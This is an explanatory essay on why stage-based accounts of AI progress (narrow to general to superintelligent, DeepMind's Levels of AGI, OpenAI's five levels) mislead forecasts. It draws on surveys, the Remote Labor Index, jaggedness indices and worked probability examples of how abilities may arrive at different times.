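# Forecasting errors from treating AI progress as a sequence of stages

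## Stage accounts of AI progress and what they assume

A stage account of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) describes that progress as an ordered series of levels, each with typical abilities and consequences. The most familiar series runs from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that a machine would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI system's solution to one of those prize problems, about 24 years before that date. Yet the best model in the results table of Anthropic's *Claude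 Fable 5.2* scored only 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects.

Anyone who had read 2047 as the date of a stage, with ordinary paid work falling to machines a bit before then and the hardest intellectual work at the very end, would have had the sequence backwards. (The pooled answers also put "every task" three years before one particular task, which can't be right. The two questions went to partly different groups of respondents, and that may be all there is to it.)

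### Basic terms

A benchmark, such as the Remote Labor Index, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that researchers can give different systems the same test.

A milestone is a specific achievement whose date people can forecast. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks of this kind, from folding laundry as fast as a clothing store employee to wiring a new house. They counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any lab chose to.

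High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a much bigger milestone in the same survey, is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. The wording comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which surveyed 352 researchers.

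Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. Writers generally use the term for AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, but they differ on which people, which tasks and how broad a range. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review eight definitions and conclude that AGI is a family of related concepts with no single threshold. Some of the vagueness comes from the term's history. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that it caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks like chess. They wanted a name for the field's older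 ambition, and the name could serve that purpose without specifying exactly what would count as achieving it.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers specified safeguards or duties when an AI system reaches it. Several AI companies have adopted such thresholds, including Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. They mostly concern particular dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, rather than general intelligence.

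### The main schemes

The terms narrow, general and superintelligent AI came into use separately, and no one person designed the sequence they form. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it among computer scientists from 2001. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the third term. "Narrow" came to describe all AI that fell short of general intelligence, including systems that beat world champions at one game.

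Google DeepMind researchers produced a far more careful scheme. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, separate performance (how well a system does a task, compared with people) from generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). Crossing the two gives a grid:

| Level | Standard on a task | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
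|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator | crowdsourced human labor |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none |

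A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but reached only the Emerging level on most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues classed them as "Emerging AGI". They did not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, but they expected that share to be very high, though below 100%.

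Critics have mostly objected to details of the DeepMind scheme. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in five steps. According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they do this because the DeepMind grid has only two columns, narrow and general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with making generality an explicit axis, but objects that there is no settled procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks.

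OpenAI's scheme is simpler. Executives showed it to staff in July 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five levels: Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. According to the Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried, a Reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools, an Agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf, an Innovator comes up with inventions, and the top level does the work of a whole organization. The company placed itself on level 1, close to level 2, and called the list a work in progress. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the scale doesn't mark where AGI falls, which is odd because building AGI is the company's stated mission.

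### Four assumptions

A full stage account, the kind from which someone could read off a forecast, needs four assumptions:

1. Bundling: abilities arrive together. A system that reaches a level on some abilities reaches it on the rest at about the same time.
2. Fixed order: abilities arrive in the same sequence every time, so a system that has a later one also has the earlier ones.
3. Sharp boundaries: the passage from one level to the next is quick and clear enough to date.
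4. Automatic consequences: once a system crosses a boundary, certain effects on work, safety or power follow.

Someone can hold any one of these without the others, and the published schemes contain fewer of them than a casual reader might suppose.

Morris and colleagues reject bundling. They expect general systems to develop unevenly, and they ask developers to publish the mixture of levels in each model's documentation. They don't assume a fixed order of skills, and they warn that the order could matter a great deal for safety, since a system that learned chemical engineering long before ethical reasoning might be dangerous. Their levels come in order only because a system can't reach the 90th percentile on a task without passing the 50th. The boundaries between levels are exact for a single task but blurry for a whole system, because they leave open what share of tasks a system must perform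 at a given level.

The assumption that "Levels of AGI" comes closest to making is that each level brings its own consequences. It associates job displacement with Expert AGI and the most extreme risks with the two levels above it, and it states that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change". It hedges the assumption by describing higher levels as "unlocking" new ways of using AI, which people then decide whether to adopt.

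OpenAI's list is mainly a claim about order. Each level names a different kind of ability, so the numbering amounts to a prediction that doctorate-level problem solving will come before days of independent action, and that both will come before invention. Charts that match successive models to a preschooler, a schoolchild and a high-school student imply a similar prediction. The published definitions don't commit OpenAI to bundling. The company has given mixed signals about sharp boundaries. Its executives could place it on a particular level, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time".

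The HLMI question requires even fewer assumptions. Because it covers every task, machines reach HLMI only when they master the last one, and they could master the others decades earlier in any order. Grace and colleagues asked about their 39 tasks separately, which suggests they didn't believe that abilities arrive together. Readers add that assumption when they take 2047 as the year AI becomes "human-level" at things in general.

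The remaining sequence, narrow, general and super, tends to combine all four assumptions, mostly because nobody has written down which of them the words imply. Gubrud's definition already required a system to rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Sarma and colleagues try to separate one part of this combination by giving different dates for when a capability first exists, when widely adopted products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can then both be right.

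Google DeepMind researchers have since loosened the scheme further. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls the 2023 levels "a series of important stages", then proposes a taxonomy of separate cognitive abilities to measure. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) keep the levels but treat each as a floor, with spikes where ability is much higher. They think systems with the right spikes could transform parts of society long before any system has an AGI-level floor. If so, a system's level alone is a poor guide to its consequences.

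### From a list of scores to one label

It helps to write this down. Suppose there are $n$ tasks and a system scores $s_i$ on task $i$. Its capability profile is the whole list, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$. A stage is a rule that turns the list into one label. For HLMI the rule is that every $s_i$ must beat the human score. For Levels of AGI it is roughly

$$L(s) = \max\{k : \text{at least a share } q \text{ of the scores are} \ge k\},$$

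where $q$ is the share that Morris and colleagues declined to fix.

Now take two invented systems and four tasks, scored from 1 (Emerging) to 5 (Superhuman), and let "most" mean three tasks out of four.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws in software | 5 | 1 |
| Bookkeeping | 2 | 4 |
| Answering customers' letters | 2 | 2 |
| Knowing when to ask a person for help | 1 | 3 |

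Both systems reach level 2 on three tasks and neither reaches level 3 on three, so both are rated Competent. They also have the same average score, 2.5. But System A finds software flaws better than any human and is bad at noticing when a task is beyond its ability. It would be useful to a criminal, and a company should think carefully before letting it run unattended. System B would be nearly useless to a criminal but a good office assistant. A regulator or a small firm looking for a bookkeeper would treat the two systems alike if they knew only the label.

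The label also depends on $q$, even when the systems themselves don't change. If two of the four tasks are enough, B becomes Expert while A stays Competent. If all four are required, both drop to Emerging.

With four tasks and five possible scores on each, there are 625 possible profiles, and 215 of them are labelled Competent. The label hides large differences between systems only if profiles like A's and B's actually occur. If abilities were tightly bundled, nearly all real systems would have scores like 2, 2, 2, 2 or 3, 3, 3, 3, and anyone who knew the label could fill in the list. How informative a stage label is therefore depends on how tightly abilities are bundled, and measured systems have quite uneven scores.

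### Why people use stages

Stage labels are easy to pass on because a minister or a journalist can remember that a system is at level 2, but not forty benchmark scores. Morris and colleagues modeled their labels on the standard levels of driving automation, which they credit with allowing clear discussion of policy for self-driving cars.

Rules also need a cutoff, because a duty has to start somewhere. If the duty depends on a list of scores, someone must decide which scores matter and how high is too high. The cutoff can concern a single ability and have nothing to do with AGI, but it can't rest on a vague label. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation fitting all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible".

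Forecasters need a question that can be resolved, which for AGI requires a detailed definition. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Despite these numerical thresholds, whether AGI has arrived is decided by the opinion of the panel itself. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expected this agreement in 2050.

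A question like this is most useful when researchers ask it repeatedly. The even-odds date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues find the same shift toward earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, under several definitions of AGI. They trust the direction of the shift much more than any of the dates.

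## How uneven AI abilities are and how this is measured

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers measured each consultant's baseline performance, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

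The team wrote two kinds of assignment, both close to the consultants' daily work. In one, the consultants invented a product and planned its launch. In the other, a brand strategy case, they had to reconcile spreadsheet figures with easily missed clues in interview notes.

Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports the results published in the journal Organization Science in March 2026. On the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants in the bottom half at baseline gained 31%, and those in the top half gained 11%. AI lowered accuracy on the brand case, where 84.5% of consultants got the right answer without it, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 plus the overview. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the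 clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

Nothing in the brand case showed participants that AI would handle it badly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between what AI can and can't do the "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look about equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. They tested only one case beyond the frontier and wrote it themselves, so the experiment can't show how much ordinary work is beyond it. The experiment also measured people using AI, which isn't quite the same as measuring AI.

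Jaggedness has since come to mean unevenness relative to people. No one is equally good at everything, so Morris and colleagues call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the typical human pattern, and jagged only where they depart from it.

### Freelance work

The contrast between the Navier–Stokes proof and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index is much larger than any in the consulting experiment. The next best models in Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 21.3% and 20.8%.

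*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them bought from experienced freelancers who had already completed them. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, product design, audio and data analysis. Each consists of the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them judge that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The headline score is the percentage of projects on which the agent succeeds.

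In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of deliverables and missing pieces in 35.7%, including eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and interactive charts.

The score then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the Center for AI Safety's update *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which Clark (2026) dates to July in *Import AI 464*. The Center had also improved the agents' setup, giving each one up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticize its drafts. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, not much less than the median freelancer's fee. Better models therefore account for only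 part of the rise up to July. They probably account for more of the jump from Fable 5.1's 17.9% to Fable 5.2's 41.3%, since both scores come from the same table.

Comparing 41.3% with a famous proof isn't fair, though, because a mathematician needs only one correct proof, however many attempts fail, while a freelancer's clients care how often the work is good enough. Coey (2026) draws a similar distinction between best-case and worst-case performance in *On Jaggedness*. A system equally good at mathematics and graphic design could still produce a celebrated theorem and a mediocre freelance record.

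GPT-5.2 performed very differently on two tests of paid work. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, it matched industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of realistic job tasks. But it completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues, who created that index, describe GDPval as covering kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, whereas their own test uses complete projects, many of them involving design, video and 3D modeling. Someone who had seen only one of these results would have badly misjudged how much paid work GPT-5.2 could do.

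AI abilities are also uneven within the index. The Center found that success rates were no lower on projects that take people longer. In July, models could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

The 41.3% figure could be too high or too low for remote work as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, where agents would probably do worse. They also left out back-end software development, because their web-based grading platform couldn't display it well, and agents would probably do better there.

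Grading is expensive, so the Center tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI agent. It calibrated this judge on older models, then ran it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.25% and 8.33%. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive AI-generated picture that was supposed to show that model. To catch the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file, and AI agents were still bad at operating such software. When an AI grader shares the weaknesses of the AI it grades, as it can, its scores partly hide how uneven that AI's abilities are.

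### Putting a number on jaggedness

Raw percentages don't measure jaggedness. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on a test of computer use and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, but perhaps the second test is simply harder for everyone. Morris and colleagues therefore measure each score against people. If a model scores $x_i$ on task $i$, and people average $\mu_i$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, its z-score is

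$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

the number of standard deviations by which it beats or trails the human average. Some z-scores would be enormous (think of a calculator doing multiplication), so the next step is to clip them at a limit $C$, such as 3:

$$z'_i = \max(-C, \min(C, z_i)).$$

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i - \bar{z}')^2}.$$

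A model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at everything has $J = 0$.

Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
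| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the z-scores, so $J$ is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro does better on both tests, and its abilities are more even because it improved more on the test where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker.

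Morris and colleagues know that two tasks are very few, and they offer the figures only to show the method. But adding more tasks wouldn't help by itself, because the index depends on which tasks are included. Suppose someone added eight more mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a z-score of 1.99. With nine mathematics scores and one visual score, $J$ would drop from 1.50 to 0.90, and the model would look as smooth as its successor without having changed.

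The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from contest entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, but the visual baseline is an ordinary human average. If both baselines were ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and the two indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3. The newer model would still be smoother, but both would look considerably more jagged.

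Clipping scores at 3 can hide extreme unevenness. If a future system were 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 400 above them at another, both scores would become 3 and $J$ would be 0, the value for a perfectly smooth system. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human standard, such as the 99.9th percentile. That would make the limit easier to interpret, but clipping would still erase differences above it.

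In the worked example, even perfect scores are too low to be clipped. A perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that got everything right would still have an index of 0.47, entirely because of how widely human scores vary on the two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 13.20 out of 15 on AIME, which left little room to improve there and plenty on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Almost any better model would have had a lower index, so the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 is weak evidence that AI is getting less jagged.

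### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the list of tasks less arbitrary by taking it from psychology. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Psychologists built the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities, from a century of human test results. The paper adapts ten of these abilities for AI and scores each out of 10 points.

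| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two years, but three of the ten abilities didn't improve. Neither model could store long-term memories, which here means continuing to learn from experience.

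Users may not notice such a gap, because developers work around it. An agent can hold a whole codebase in its context window (the text a model can take in at once), which hides its inability to remember the codebase next week. A search tool also hides unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

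The profile is good at finding weaknesses, which a list of famous proofs misses, but it can't register strengths far above the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, which covers arithmetic through calculus, so a later model that solves a Millennium Prize problem would also score 10.

Adding the scores into one total can hide unevenness, as labels do. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that speed should count toward general intelligence in a system that retains nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequate performance across all the abilities, and varies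 an exponent in the formula that combines their scores. The choice of formula can change the result greatly. For example, a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero.

### Where the unevenness comes from

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the text of an October 2025 talk, Toner suggests four causes of AI's uneven abilities. The most familiar is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that pass some check. Developers can easily check a mathematical answer or a piece of code, so models have improved very fast at both, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was any good. Toner's more everyday example is planning a child's summer camps, which isn't intellectually demanding but has no obvious score.

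AI abilities are also uneven because some tasks' context is easier to give a model than others'. A codebase is text, so a programmer can paste it into a model. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages finances at her Georgetown University research center. The colleague deals with clumsy web portals and out-of-date guidance, and has to know whom to phone when something goes wrong. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper on the consulting experiment, gives a similar example in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing). A team used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, which would ordinarily take about 12 years of work. But the model couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so the process still needed a person.

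Toner also cites adversaries as a cause of the unevenness. A shop's website or an army has to expect people who will try to fool its AI, while nobody on a scientific team is trying to do so. Her last cause is physical work, which is part of even some desk jobs. An event planner, for example, does better after walking through the venue. She describes her husband's chemistry lab, where someone had taped a takeout container to a piece of equipment, as a place where hands-on experience is very hard to replace.

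The Remote Labor Index is a rough test of this list because its design removes most of the causes. Each project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, and involves no adversary, physical work or contact with a client. Only the difficulty of checking quality remains, yet the best model still failed at 58.7% of the projects. Either that difficulty is a large obstacle by itself or the list is missing something. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that agents often couldn't verify their own work, especially buildings, games and websites, which have to be viewed and tried out. The Center for AI Safety got better results by adding the second agent, which opened the files and criticized them as a demanding client would. Both observations suggest that checking matters while a model is working as well as during training.

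AI companies' priorities also shape the frontier. Mollick borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a weak point that holds back a whole system. Companies concentrate on these points, and when they fix one, the abilities that depended on it can improve all at once. He thinks this happened with slide decks. Models could already summarize a book well, but their slides stayed dull until image generation became good enough to draw each slide as a picture.

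Some writers use evolution to explain why AI abilities are uneven, and Moravec's paradox is the best-known observation of that kind. Coey is skeptical because AI has steadily caught up with people at recognizing faces, producing language and reasoning about social situations, all of which evolution presumably rewarded.

### Do abilities rise together?

A model's abilities can be uneven and still be related. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities correlate strongly with the computation used in pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. If two abilities both grow with computation, they will also correlate with each other. Factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many scores, would then tend to find one large general factor, much as it does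 in human intelligence tests. Capability indices, which merge many benchmarks into one number, rely on these correlations.

Anthropic's results show the same unevenness on a small scale. Fable 5.2 did better than Fable 5.1 on all eleven tests in its table that have scores for both models, but the gains ranged from 4.6 percentage points on a test of knowledge work to 37.3 on simulated robotics.

Models of similar strength rank less consistently across tests. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are almost tied on the Remote Labor Index, but Opus 5.5 leads by 10.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, and GPT-6 Astra leads by 9.4 points on a test of scientific research. Anthropic chose the tests, so they aren't a neutral sample. A general factor may mostly separate weak models from strong ones. Similarly, children's heights correlate with their vocabularies in a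 sample that runs from toddlers to teenagers, but the correlation is not much use for comparing two ten-year-olds.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes a stronger claim, that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. This goes too far as a claim about differences between models, but it's more convincing about a single model's successes and failures. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on simple word problems when they added irrelevant details, such as that five of the kiwis in a count were a bit small. A child who can solve the original problem can usually ignore such details. Correlations across models can't rule out these gaps or show how far each ability is from the human level, so abilities can rise together and still reach that level years apart.

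### Will the unevenness last?

Part of this dispute is about what would count as an end to jaggedness. Mollick attributes to Tomas Pueyo the view that human ability is mostly fixed while AI ability grows rapidly, so AI will eventually surpass people even at the tasks it does worst. AI's abilities could then stay as uneven as ever, but its weaknesses would no longer protect anyone's job. Mollick replies that some weaknesses may not improve much. His main example is memory, since models still didn't learn permanently from new tasks when he wrote.

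Other people expect the profile itself to even out. Toner, who disagrees, says they argue that once AI can automate AI research, it can do the research needed to fix its remaining weaknesses. Morris and colleagues mention a similar possibility, though they expect jaggedness to endure. The outcome depends largely on whether the original causes of the unevenness persist. An automated researcher would still need some way to tell whether a new model had become better at business strategy or summer camps. If it could build realistic simulations, or find training methods that need much less feedback, Toner's first cause would largely disappear. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, thinks the problem is fundamental. The Yale Review quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

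There is little direct evidence on whether AI abilities are becoming more or less uneven. Coey wrote in May 2026 that the gap between best and worst performance was growing, because the best kept improving while every model still made basic mistakes, but he gives no measurements. The Gemini figures suggest the opposite, but they suffer from the ceiling problem. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months, which shows that AI can improve quickly in an area where it was very weak. This doesn't show that AI abilities became more even overall, since mathematical ability rose over the same period beyond what tests with a maximum score can measure. The most likely course is probably that particular weaknesses keep disappearing, sometimes within a single model release, while new strengths keep abilities uneven.

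If so, waiting for the last weakness to disappear is a poor way to judge how capable AI has become. Coey points out that by the time an AI with very uneven abilities reaches human level at its worst task, it will already be far beyond people on average. Its worst performance is therefore a lagging indicator, even though judging by it seems cautious. Coey can imagine an AI that reproduces Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what physicists knew in 1904, but still loses to the best human at selling business software.

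## Forecasting one date for many abilities

Anyone who forecasts the year when AI becomes "human-level" is giving one date to many abilities. Those abilities need not arrive together, even if a single underlying quantity fully determines all of them. The general factor in benchmark scores is the best argument for using one date, but it is therefore not enough to justify it.

### One growing ability, three dates

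Let $g(t)$ be general ability in year $t$, and suppose that nothing else affects performance. A system's lead over people on task $i$ is then

$$s_i(t) = g(t) - \theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the amount of general ability at which machines draw level with people on that task. Now take three tasks with thresholds of 2, 5 and 11, and let general ability start at zero and grow by one unit a year.

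| Year | Lead on task A (threshold 2) | Lead on task B (threshold 5) | Lead on task C (threshold 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −5 | −11 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

All three columns rise by the same amount each year, so any two of them correlate perfectly, and a factor analysis would find only one factor. But machines reach human level in year 2 on the first task, year 5 on the second and year 11 on the third. The correlations don't show these differences in timing, because each human-level threshold is a constant, and subtracting a constant from a set of scores doesn't change how they correlate with other scores.

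A forecaster who averaged the thresholds would predict human-level AI in year 6. By then machines would have been ahead for four years on task A and one year on task B, and they would need another five years for task C.

How much this matters depends on how fast general ability grows. If it grows by $r$ units a year, the gap between the first arrival and the last is $(\theta_{\max} - \theta_{\min})/r$, which is nine years here but only three if growth is three times as fast. If general ability starts at 1 and doubles every year, the three abilities arrive after 1, 2.3 and 3.5 years. So people who expect AI to speed up its own development enormously have a reasonable argument for naming a single year, because they think AI will master the tasks so quickly that the differences between them hardly matter. But a general factor is not evidence that growth will be that fast.

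Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that even very fast growth would be enough. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he compared a superintelligence fresh out of a data center to a brilliant new graduate, who may be the most promising applicant for any job but still isn't ready to run Apple. Some skills take experience, and some experience (living through a business cycle, say) takes calendar time. In the notation above, each task gets its own delay $d_i$:

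$$t_i = g^{-1}(\theta_i) + d_i.$$

Faster growth in $g$ shrinks the first term but does not change the second. Ord guesses that the delay before an AI performs at a senior level is between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. He allows that pooling the experience of many copies, or practicing in simulations, could shorten the delay.

### What bundling does to probabilities

Most careful forecasters give probabilities as well as dates, which makes the error from bundling abilities harder to see. Suppose each of five abilities has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance that all five arrive by then is 60% if they arrive together, but about 8% ($0.6^5$) if they are independent.

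The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since the same money, chips and researchers advance many abilities at once. For a rough middle case, suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. Each ability has a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 under fast progress and a 30% chance under slow progress, so each is still 60% likely overall.

| How the five abilities are related | All five by 2030 | At least one by 2030 |
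|---|---|---|
| They arrive together | 60% | 60% |
| They share a pace of progress but are otherwise independent | 30% | 92% |
| They are independent | 8% | 99% |

Bundling therefore makes the complete package look too likely and the first arrival look too unlikely. Someone worried about a single dangerous ability should care mostly about the right-hand column, where treating the five as one package leaves a 40% chance that none arrives by 2030, compared with only 8% in the middle case.

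Anthropic made a forecast of this kind in March 2025, in its recommendations for the US government's AI action plan. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. The first property on its list was intellectual ability at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. That property alone combines several forecasts under one date, and the list included others. The mathematics part now looks very good, given the Navier–Stokes proof, but the other abilities could still arrive late. Anyone scoring the forecast will have to decide how to score a list that has partly come true.

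The annual State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich, counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met, however easy some were. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade the report's latest AGI forecast, reports that two of the previous year's ten predictions came true, five came partly true and three failed. The final prediction in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". As Lee points out, it has no definition, so there are no conditions to check.

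### Mistaking one feat for the whole

People have made the same mistake with single achievements. In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". If playing chess well takes general intelligence, then a program that can beat the best human players must be about as far away as general intelligence is. Douglas Hofstadter reasoned this way in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost to IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

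Simon and Newell were optimists, though. Also in 1958, they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and by 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. The belief that chess ability will arrive together with all the others can therefore make forecasts either too early or too late. Someone who thinks general intelligence is distant will expect chess to be distant too, while someone who thinks machines will soon master chess, or have just done so, will expect the other abilities to follow soon.

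The Turing test is the best recent example of AI achieving one feat without the other abilities people expected to come with it. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for human in a written conversation, and for decades many people treated success as roughly equivalent to human-level AI. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was which. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular sort of person, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time.

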